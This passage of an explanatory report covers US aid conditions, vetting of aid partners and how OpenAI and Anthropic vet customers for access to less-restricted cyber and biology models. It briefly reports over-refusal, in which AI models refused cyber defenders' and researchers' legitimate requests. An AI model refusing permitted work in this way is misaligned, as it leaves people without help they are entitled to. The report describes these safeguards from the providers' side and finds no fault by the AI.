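Later evidence makes the second objection less convincing. *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank* traces Kilby's result to years when the president's party did not control Congress. Borrowers have no obvious reason to become more or less deserving when control of Congress changes, but a president who can't get money for friendly governments from Congress has a reason to seek it from the World Bank. Kilby found no convincing evidence of consistent US influence in a similar test on the Inter-American Development Bank. However, Steinwand and Stone (2007), who reviewed the statistical research on the IMF in *The International Monetary Fund*, saw the influence of its major shareholders at every stage, from who gets a programme to how strictly the IMF enforces it.

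Donors also pay for favours that are not written into any loan agreement. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries, which serve two-year terms. *How Much is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid countries received while on the council with the aid they received before and after. US aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8%. A country that usually got $50 million a year from the United States would get about $80 million while on the council.

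The extra aid arrived with the seat and ended with it, and was larger in years when the council faced important decisions. Kuziemko and Werker use this pattern to answer two innocent explanations, that a country won a seat because its standing in the world was already rising, or that it used the seat to draw attention to its needs. Bribery explains this timing better than a gradual rise in standing would. Much of the UN increase came through UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. The study measures payments but does not show how many votes they changed.

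These findings are relevant to any provider that is also a government. When a recipient has something else the government wants, such as a vote or a military base, the government risks losing it by cutting the recipient off, and the recipient knows this.

### Judging governments on their record

After adjustment lending had disappointed, the US Congress tried rewarding countries for what they had already done. In 2004 it set up the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an agency that gives large grants to poor countries with good records. The MCC publishes a scorecard for each candidate. For much of its history, the scorecard had 20 indicators covering government, health and education, and economic policy, and a country usually had to pass at least half of them. It also had to pass tests on corruption and on political rights or civil liberties, regardless of its other scores.

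Most of the data in the Millennium Challenge Corporation's (MCC) scorecard come from outside bodies such as the World Bank and the research group Freedom House, so a country can't pass by making promises, and anyone can check the result. But on many indicators, a country passes only if it beats the median of countries with similar incomes, so a government whose score stays the same can fail because other countries improved. Corruption scores are also rough estimates, and a country close to the median may pass or fail by chance. The MCC's board can consider other factors, which brings back some of the discretion the scorecard was meant to limit.

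Some evidence suggests that the prospect of a grant led to reform. In 2012 the economists Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher compared countries that could hope for MCC money with others that could not. They found a strong improvement in control of corruption soon after the US announced the scheme. The effect faded as governments became less sure of when the money would come and how much they would get. The MCC has also been willing to stop paying. In 2009 it ended its grant to Madagascar after a coup, which was easy to detect.

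The Leahy laws apply a condition on conduct to a much smaller recipient, the individual unit of a foreign security force. The laws, which date from the late 1990s and are named after Senator Patrick Leahy, forbid the United States to assist a unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or an unlawful killing. For example, if an army battalion applies for US training, the US embassy checks the names of the unit and its commander for reports of abuses, and State Department officials in Washington then check again. A credible report blocks the training, though the main version of the law allows aid to resume if the unit's government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

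Officials review what a battalion has already done, so they don't have to guess what it intends to do with its training. Serious abuses often leave witnesses, bodies or court records. In the early 2010s the State Department rejected only about 1% of cases outright and suspended a larger share.

The Leahy law is much harder to apply when the United States gives weapons or money to a whole army, because officials may not know which unit will receive them. Israel is the best-known case. In April 2024 the State Department said five Israeli units had committed gross violations of human rights before the war that began in October 2023. It found that Israel had dealt adequately with the violations by four of the units, and it cleared the fifth in August, so none lost aid. Charles Blaha, who had run the State Department office responsible for Leahy vetting, argued that reviews of Israeli units took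 longer and involved more senior officials than reviews for other countries. Secretary of State Antony Blinken denied any double standard.

Conditions on how recipients behave are therefore workable when outsiders can see a violation and the donor can trace it to a particular recipient. Even then, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough, which is hardest when the recipient is an ally.

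### Vetting the people who run aid projects

Donors also screen the charities and companies that carry out their projects. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the main provider of US aid until 2025, vetted its partners because it wanted to keep its money from reaching terrorists. It was already doing this in the West Bank and Gaza when it proposed a wider Partner Vetting System in 2007. After years of criticism, the proposal became a pilot in five countries, and the rule for grants (USAID, 2015) took effect in July 2015.

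USAID first decided whether a project was risky enough to vet, taking into account the location, the type of work and the amount of money. A charity that wanted to run a clinic in a risky area then had to fill in a form with personal details of its "key individuals", such as their dates of birth, nationalities and identity numbers. These individuals included the charity's directors and senior officers and the project's managers.

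USAID checked these details against non-public government databases. The law firm Wiley's *USAID Adopts Pilot Program to Enhance Vetting of Contractors and Grantees* points out that the official sanctions list contains only public information, while the new system could draw on everything the government held about terrorism. If a name matched, officials had to work out whether it was the same person. According to the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, one valid match disqualified the whole organisation, which then had seven days to ask USAID to reconsider. A successful applicant had to submit a new form within 15 days if any of its key individuals changed.

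In *West Bank and Gaza Partner Vetting Audit* (2026), USAID's inspector general reviewed four awards from January 2023 to October 2024 and reported that USAID had rejected only five of the 627 organisations and individuals it vetted, or 0.8%. The low rate may mean that the vetting missed some applicants with links to terrorists, or that almost none had such links. The rate also excludes any groups that the vetting deterred from applying. The inspector general also found that USAID had vetted selectively, and suggested that the administration reconsider the exemptions.

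Charities feared that the vetting would make local people see aid workers as informers for US intelligence, which could get staff killed. The Charity & Security Network argued in 2013 that there was no evidence of USAID money reaching terrorist groups, and InterAction, a coalition of US aid charities, judged in a 2016 study that USAID had not justified a worldwide rollout. *USAID's Partner Vetting System*, by POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns against government waste, called the system controversial but necessary, arguing that better vetting makes it safer to spend public money abroad.

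The strongest complaint was about due process. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities protest proposed change in federal foreign aid rules* reported that USAID proposed to exempt the system from parts of the US privacy law and said it could neither confirm nor deny that any individual had passed. A person whose name matched a terrorist's might lose a job without learning why. USAID answered that it was not building a blacklist and that failing one check would not count against an organisation's other bids. That addresses part of the fear, but people still can't correct a mistake in the database if they don't know what it contains.

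### Conditions on what recipients say

Some donors want recipients to hold, or at least express, particular views. The longest-running example is the Mexico City Policy, which President Ronald Reagan's administration announced at a 1984 conference in Mexico City. US law already barred foreign groups from spending US aid on abortion as a method of family planning. To receive US family planning funds under the new policy, they also had to certify that they would not perform or promote it with money from any source. Opponents call the policy the "global gag rule" because it covers advice and lobbying as well as performing abortions. Since then, Republican presidents have imposed it and Democratic presidents have lifted it. It has applied for 23 of the past 42 years, according to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), an explainer that the health research group KFF keeps up to date.

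This on-and-off history makes the policy unusually easy to study. In 2019 Nina Brooks, Eran Bendavid and Grant Miller used surveys of more than 740,000 women in 26 countries in sub-Saharan Africa to compare countries that relied heavily on US family-planning aid with countries that relied on it less. They looked at the years before, during and after 2001 to 2008, when President George W. Bush had the policy in force. While it was in force, the abortion rate in the countries that relied heavily on the aid rose by about 40% relative to the others, use of modern contraception fell by about 14% and pregnancies rose by about 12%. The likely reason is that some groups that refused the terms were also major suppliers of contraceptives.

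The main objection is that many women don't tell survey workers about their abortions, and the researchers had to infer which pregnancies had ended in one. Under-reporting would explain the result only if it fell in the more exposed countries while the policy was in force and rose again afterwards. Contraceptive use, which women have less reason to hide, also supports the finding, because it recovered after President Barack Obama lifted the policy in 2009. *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health* summarises an earlier study by Bendavid and others, which covered 261,116 women in 20 African countries. That study found that the odds of a reported abortion had risen 2.55 times as much where exposure to the policy was high as where it was low.

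So a policy against abortion appears to have increased it. Its supporters also want to keep taxpayers from supporting organisations that provide abortions, and the surveys don't measure whether it achieved that. Most organisations accepted the money. According to a GAO count cited by KFF, the first Trump administration applied a wider version of the policy to more than 1,300 health projects between May 2017 and September 2018, and organisations refused the terms in 54 cases, giving up $153 million. But many of those that accepted went further than the policy required. KFF's review of the research describes groups that were confused about the rules and dropped work they could legally have continued.

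The *anti-prostitution pledge* went further by requiring organisations to take a position rather than stay silent. In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV abroad, with two conditions. Nobody could use the money to promote prostitution or its legalisation, and almost every organisation that took the money had to adopt a policy "explicitly opposing" prostitution. Several US charities objected to the second condition. They wanted to remain neutral because they ran HIV programmes for sex workers, who might not trust an organisation that had publicly condemned their work.

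The charities won by six votes to two in the Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the government may decide what its money pays for, and that a group which dislikes the terms can usually decline the money. But he held that the government can't use the money to control what a recipient says outside the programme. In one earlier case he cited, the Court let Congress refuse tax-exempt status to charities that lobbied heavily, because they could still lobby through a separate organisation. In another, it struck down a ban on editorials by publicly funded broadcasters, because even a station that got 1% of its budget from the government would have had to stop airing them altogether.

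Like the ban on editorials, the pledge affected what a charity could say outside the funded programme, because a charity can't oppose prostitution while spending government money and be neutral about it the rest of the time. Roberts wrote that the pledge went beyond setting the limits of a programme to "defining the recipient". The government suggested that charities could express other views through affiliates. Roberts replied that the charity would look hypocritical if the public identified the affiliate with it, and would still not have spoken for itself if the public saw the two as separate.

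Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, considered the pledge an ordinary way to choose suitable partners. He argued that the government need not hire people who oppose its goals, and that nobody would complain if it refused to distribute food through Hamas. He also argued that money is fungible, meaning that a grant for one purpose frees up a group's own money for another. That can happen, but the government offered no evidence that it was happening here, and it conceded that the first condition was enough to keep federal money from being spent on the forbidden purposes. The majority also noted that the pledge stayed in force after the government had chosen its partners, so it did more than help select them.

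The same charities then asked the courts to free their foreign affiliates from the pledge. They lost five to three in the Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and that a company incorporated abroad is legally separate from the American group whose name it shares. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the case was about the American groups, which speak to the world through those affiliates.

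A charity's New York office can stay neutral on prostitution and still get the money, but its affiliate in Kenya, which has the same name and logo, must condemn prostitution to get it. In the United States, screening foreign recipients by their opinions faces far fewer legal obstacles than screening Americans by theirs.

### Aid after USAID

After returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump froze most foreign aid and reinstated the Mexico City Policy. By March his administration had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, and on July 1, 2025 the State Department took over the rest. The British charity MSI Reproductive Choices told NPR that it lost $15 million because of the reinstated policy, and it closed half of its outreach teams in Zimbabwe (*Trump expands policy banning aid to groups abroad*, 2026).

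In January 2026 the State Department went further with three rules that took effect on February 26. One extends the abortion policy. The others forbid recipients to promote "gender ideology" or "discriminatory equity ideology", the administration's terms for, roughly, transgender identity and diversity programmes. The rules bind recipients once the department writes them into their grants, and recipients must pass them on to anyone they fund, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Final Rule Implementing "Mexico City Policy"*. KFF estimates that the rules could affect up to $39.8 billion of aid and almost 2,600 direct recipients. The abortion policy in Trump's first term covered $7.3 billion.

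How much a recipient has to give up depends on what kind of body it is:

- *Foreign charities and international organisations* must follow the rules in all their work outside the United States, whoever pays for it. They also can't fund other foreign groups that break them.
- *US charities* may still promote the forbidden ideas with their own money if they keep that work separate, though they can't provide abortions as family planning abroad with any money.
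- *Foreign governments* face the rules only if the State Department decides to apply them, and then only for the US money.

The gap between how the rules treat foreign and American charities closely matches the two Supreme Court rulings, while the treatment of governments depends on diplomacy. The Secretary of State can also waive the rules for anyone for national security or foreign policy reasons, so the administration can enforce them strictly against a small charity and waive them for a useful ally.

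Supporters say that Americans should not have to pay for causes they reject. Elyssa Koren of ADF International, a group that opposes abortion rights, told NPR that the rules also respect poor countries that have suffered "ideological colonization" through US aid. InterAction (2026) warned that the rules will slow emergency relief. Devex's *New US funding rules tie aid to abortion, gender ideology, DEI bans* describes them as vague in places, which makes them hard to obey and invites the same over-caution as the Mexico City Policy. Health advocates cited in Roll Call's *'Mexico City' policy expansion to affect estimated $40B in aid* (2026) say that organisations may also have to choose between taking US money and obeying their own country's laws against discrimination. An organisation in that position can ask the State Department for an exemption, but the department does not have to grant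 one.

A federal court in Rhode Island threw out similar conditions on grants inside the United States in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates HHS And HUD Grant Conditions Tied To DEI*, the court ruled that two departments had failed to give proper reasons for the conditions. It did not decide whether the conditions were constitutional, so the departments could try again with a better explanation. Congress might also intervene. The Center for Global Development's *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will have more room to oversee aid when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. But no Congress has yet managed to repeal the Mexico City Policy by law.

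Norwegian People's Aid, which clears landmines in several countries, has faced both a narrow and a broad version of these terms. The State Department was its largest donor for mine clearance. In 2025 its board agreed to continue under terms that restricted diversity work within US-funded projects, although those terms never appeared in its contracts. The 2026 terms covered everything the organisation did, including work that Norway paid for. It spent months seeking a waiver, failed to get one, and gave up almost 400 million kroner (about $40 million) a year.

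The lost funding was about 40% of Norwegian People's Aid's income for mine clearance and disarmament. The organisation expects the loss to affect about 1,700 jobs, end its work in Palau and perhaps Vietnam, and shrink its operations in Laos, Iraq and Cambodia. It also expects other mine-clearing groups to accept the terms and take over some of the work. If they do, the State Department will have chosen its mine clearers partly by their positions on abortion and gender, which don't indicate how well they clear mines.

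## How do AI companies decide who may use their most capable models?

AI companies apply some rules to every customer and vet those who want help with dangerous subjects. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published a good deal about how they do this.

### Rules for every customer

The simplest rule restricts access by location. Anthropic lists the countries where it offers its services and forbids use anywhere else. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But a company in an unsupported country can set up a subsidiary in a supported one and buy access through it. Anthropic found that Chinese companies were doing this and changed its terms in September 2025.

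Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation that is controlled from an unsupported region through ownership, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. For example, if a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, the firm can't use Claude, although Singapore is a supported country. A Dutch company wholly owned by the Singapore firm can't use Claude either.

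Longer ownership chains are harder to judge. If the Singapore firm owned only 60% of the Dutch company, the Shanghai company's share would be 36% (60% of 60%), but that company could still outvote the other shareholders at both firms. The announcement gives no method for this case, but its wording about control suggests that Anthropic would refuse the Dutch company. The same wording could cover a 50–50 joint venture, or a firm whose 40% Chinese owner picks the board. The US government's suspended Affiliates Rule would cover the joint venture but not the firm with the 40% owner, because the rule is based only on ownership.

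Anthropic's main reason for the ownership rule is that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worries that these companies will train competing models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic uses ownership as a proxy for both risks. The rule covers organisations, so a Chinese citizen who works for a German company can still use Claude there. The rule's weak point is probably identifying the owners, since even banks, which are legally required to ask, often take the customer's word.

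Both companies also publish usage policies, which prohibit certain activities for all users. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, even its most thoroughly vetted customers may not use Claude for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or election interference.

Most customers never face stricter checks than these. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names. Anyone in a supported country can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against dangerous uses in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and only vetted users can use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

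In September 2026 Anthropic began letting ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities with its then-current Fable model, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The model's safeguards still redirected requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) to Opus, another line of models. The hospital's security team could therefore look for flaws in its patient-records program without vetting. But it would need approval to have the strongest model build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

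### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, all financial, technology or security firms. OpenAI also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and British government institutes that test AI systems. Teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure could apply for a share of $10 million in free usage.

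By June, OpenAI had three levels of access, set out in its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. The public got GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with looser ones, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work. Many defenders still found that leading models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

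In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak, which also covers its other security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the tiers differ. *Daybreak Blue* removed the outer guardrails that screen security requests to a general-purpose model, but the model still refused what OpenAI had trained it to refuse. *Daybreak Red* added models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

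OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. Blue access therefore made almost no difference for these requests, but the test doesn't show how much it helped with more routine work such as analysing malware, because OpenAI built the test from requests for offensive work.

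What each tier unlocks has changed again since August. By late November, OpenAI had the following arrangement:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and other earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
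| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A defender with only Blue approval therefore gets no extra help from the newest models. OpenAI has been tightening access as its models improve. It rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model with "critical" cyber capability, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of Daybreak organisations got it first. In August OpenAI also offered both tiers to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red access as an exception.

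The capability rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes that the framework governs how capable a model is but not who may use it. Applicants have to look for the rules on access in the application form and the contract.

Applicants use the form to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work it wants to do. The person applying must also pass a government ID check. A large contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last factor has little to do with how dangerous an applicant is. It could favour a large bank over a small town's water utility that is no more likely to misuse a model, because the bank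 can do more for everyone else's security.

The contract terms, as OpenAI published them in August, make the applicant responsible for a good deal:

- The customer must attest that its answers are true and report any material change to them. A false answer, or a failure to report a change, is a breach of contract.
- Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security work. The customer may not share its login credentials with outsiders or resell the model's capabilities without written consent.
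- If the customer suspects that anyone has misused its access, it must tell OpenAI at once.
- If a third party wins damages over use that breaks these terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. This is an indemnity, and the usual contractual limit on the customer's liability does not apply.

Suppose an employee at an approved company uses its account to break into a competitor's network, and the competitor sues OpenAI and wins. The employee's company would have to pay the damages, however large, so a company with assets to lose has a strong reason to monitor its staff. A criminal who applies through a shell company has much less to lose. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

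Extra terms apply to government work. The first question on the current form is whether the applicant is a government body or is acting for one. The August terms allow these users to do defensive work for an approved government mission, or to protect infrastructure that a government has validated. They may not use this access for offensive operations, and contractors may not use it for their own corporate security or to develop commercial products.

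The ban on serving outsiders has one exception. A separate partner programme lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into products for their own customers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic began by choosing recipients itself. When it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, the first organisations to get Claude Mythos Preview included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*, 2026). Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before other companies released similar models or attackers got hold of one. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. US export controls then interrupted access to the next version,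 Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations once the government approved.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to help people without vetting them so closely. It argued that letting someone prompt the model directly carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less chance to do that. Anthropic therefore let its business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code without being able to prompt it, and began helping security companies build the model into their products.

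Restricting outputs is a sensible way to reach organisations that would struggle with a full application. It doesn't remove the risk, since a list of flaws in a program is useful to an attacker who has the code. It also doesn't help people whose job is to attack systems. They need to direct the model themselves, and for them Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program. The programme previously had a single level and covered only weaker models. Since October 6, 2026 it has had three tiers and has included the Mythos models:

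| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, infrastructure operators and individuals such as independent researchers | Testing firms and "red teams", which attack their own organisation's systems to test them | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, aircraft systems and bank transfers |
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
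| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a record in security testing | Also proof of authority to test these systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
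| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, so a European grid operator that applies has to satisfy both. Most companies that run critical infrastructure don't need top-tier access, and Anthropic directs those that only defend their systems to the first tier.

Approval also lets Anthropic see more of what customers do. By default, it keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt.

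### One small firm's application

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has six employees. Its clients pay it to break into their systems and report how it got in. Fable won't help with the break-in, so the firm decides to apply for Red Team Access.

The firm has a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it must first open an account on the Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers. An administrator then submits the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and verifies her own identity. She describes the firm's work and attests that it has the security controls the tier requires, including background checks. Some of these controls, such as blocking unexpected outgoing network traffic, may be new to a company of six.

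She then has to show that the firm really does this work. Any one of four things in the firm's name would do:

- a role assigning official numbers to newly found vulnerabilities (known as CVE numbers);
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyberattacks;
- recent public credit for finding a numbered vulnerability;
- a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST.

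Our firm has none of these, so it must meet every requirement on a second list. It must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. At least two of its testers must hold certifications in offensive security, such as the OSCP. It must also supply a client reference, a test report or a contract from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

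These requirements are easier on small firms than on new ones. Two certified testers with one satisfied client could qualify, while a larger firm founded eight months ago could qualify only if it had found a vulnerability and received public credit for it, which is a fairly good test of skill. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. This makes it harder to invent a firm, but a criminal who has worked as a genuine tester would still have the right documents. Whether such evidence can show what someone intends is a separate problem.

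In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Oddly, neither list for testing firms includes this requirement, although these firms mostly attack systems that belong to other people. The closest item is the contract or client reference, but it covers only one past job.

While the firm waits, Anthropic gives it Defense Access if it qualifies. Suppose approval for Red Team Access arrives after three weeks. The firm still can't use this access for clients, because the approval covers only work on its own systems and independent research into vulnerabilities. To offer a "managed service", it must apply again, name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility, and explain who operates the model and what clients receive. Its staff must review everything before the client sees it, and the client can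 never prompt the model or read its raw output.

This second decision takes about a week, so the firm can start work for clients roughly a month after it first applied. Each further service would need its own approval, and Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without that approval. OpenAI appears to be less strict on this point. An approved organisation's staff may use Daybreak on a system they don't own if they have explicit permission to test it, though they can't let the system's owner use Daybreak.

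### Why biology programmes look at the institution

Biology requests are ambiguous in the same way as security requests, and AI companies restrict them for similar reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology safeguards to interfere less with harmless questions. It says the newer safeguards trigger 85% less often on basic biology and harmless medical questions than the originals. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5 still passed work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, so professionals could not use it for research or drug development.

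OpenAI began with a small scheme for institutions that already had contracts with it. In OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still refuse to help make weapons. OpenAI now offers organisations two further kinds of access.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models. Applicants must prove that they belong to the organisation they apply for, and their research must fit its mission. A property company, for example, would have trouble justifying vaccine research. Approved uses include drug and vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and investors' checks on biotech companies. OpenAI also asks whether the organisation has a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation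 must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also indemnifies OpenAI, but the biology terms lack the clause in the Daybreak terms that lifts the usual limit on a customer's liability.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable life-sciences model, has stricter access criteria. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an applicant organisation must be doing legitimate research with "clear public benefit", such as improving public health or strengthening defences against biological attack. It must also have strong safety oversight and give access only to people with an approved need. OpenAI can therefore refuse a harmless request because its benefits are mostly private.

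Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. In September the program had enrolled only its first participants, but life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Approval for security work does not extend to the life sciences, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about biological viruses meets the same safeguards as anyone else.

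These programmes put more weight on institutions than the cyber programmes do, for good reason. Security researchers often work alone, and they leave a public record of the flaws they find. The company can also limit them to systems they own or have permission to test. But a question about making a virus spread more easily has no owner who can give permission. The nearest equivalent to an owner is an institution with a biosafety committee, which reviews experiments before they begin. Laboratory biology also needs equipment and materials, so most legitimate researchers already belong to an institution.

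The harm is also harder to undo, because nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread the way a software company can patch a flaw after an attack. That makes the provider more willing to refuse legitimate users, and more worried about a single bad employee in a respectable laboratory. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Checking his employer's mission would not have excluded him. An AI company cannot supervise every scientist itself, so it asks the institution to do it.

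This arrangement disadvantages people without an institution. An independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access on her own, but OpenAI offers its biology access only to organisations, so a retired virologist would have to find a university or company to apply for him. The arrangement also relies heavily on organisations vouching for themselves. An organisation can tick a box to confirm that it has controls against insider threats, and OpenAI can ask for documents, but these may not show how well the controls work in practice.

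### Who decides, and what a refused applicant can do

The companies make nearly all of these decisions themselves, and they differ mainly in how much they tell applicants beforehand:

| Programme | Who decides | What applicants know in advance | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI | The tiers, the factors it considers and the contract terms | No stated right to reasons or an appeal |
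| OpenAI biology programmes | OpenAI | General criteria, plus contract terms for the general models | No stated right to reasons or an appeal; GPT-Rosalind applicants may be eligible later |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | The evidence for each tier and most target review times | The applicant keeps any lower tier and can reapply after seven days |
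| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, which developed it with the US government | Announcements describe its purpose and who it is for | Announcements describe no process |

Anthropic's list of required evidence helps honest applicants to its cyber programme. A testing firm can see what it lacks before applying, and a firm that meets every requirement but is refused has grounds to complain publicly. OpenAI's broader factors give a refused firm much less basis for a complaint, but they may also be harder to game, since an impostor doesn't know exactly which documents to obtain. Anthropic keeps some of that protection by warning that meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, though this also weakens the honest firm's complaint.

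Neither company promises to explain a refusal or let anyone outside the company review it. Anthropic emails a decision or a request for more information, and suggests reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. That works well for a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but helps little if Anthropic has confused the firm with another company, because the firm may not know what to correct. The US government has to do somewhat better in comparable cases. It needs specific facts before it puts a foreign company on the Entity List, and USAID gave charities that failed its vetting seven days to ask for reconsideration.

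The companies can reply that they are private sellers, and that a refused applicant can still use the ordinary models. Giving detailed reasons for a refusal could also teach a criminal what to change before reapplying. These arguments are fair as long as the ordinary models are nearly as useful for defence, but they are weaker for exploit work, where OpenAI measured a gap of 1.5% against 95% in its own test.

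Customers also have little protection after approval. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's broader terms let it suspend a customer without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for the safety or security of its services or business.

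## How well do identity checks work, and whom do they wrongly keep out?

OpenAI and Anthropic check who an applicant is before they consider what she wants to do. A full check of the six-person testing firm's administrator would have five parts.

A user first photographs a government-issued identity document. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, and a contractor, Persona, runs the check. Software reads the document and looks for signs of forgery. Passing this check shows that the document looks genuine, but not that it belongs to the person holding it.

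She may then have to take a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. A *liveness* test checks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture of one. Together, these checks link the document to someone who is present.

When a provider looks up a company's registration number, a match shows that the company exists but reveals little about who controls it. In many countries, anyone can register a company cheaply within days.

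The administrator and the firm could both be real but unconnected, so the provider also needs proof that she is authorized to act for the firm. The provider can email an address on the firm's own domain, look for her name among the registered directors, or call a phone number that it found independently.

Finally, a secure login ties later use to the person who passed the identity check. Passwords do this badly because people can copy them. With a *passkey* or a physical security key, the user's device creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the provider. At each login, the provider sends a random message, the device signs it with the secret number, and the provider checks the signature with the number it holds. The device signs only for the provider's real web address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. A valid signature shows that someone has the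 device and can unlock it, but that person could be a colleague who borrowed it. Programs usually log in with an access key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. This is presumably why Anthropic requires its vetted cyber customers to replace their keys every seven days.

### How often the checks go wrong

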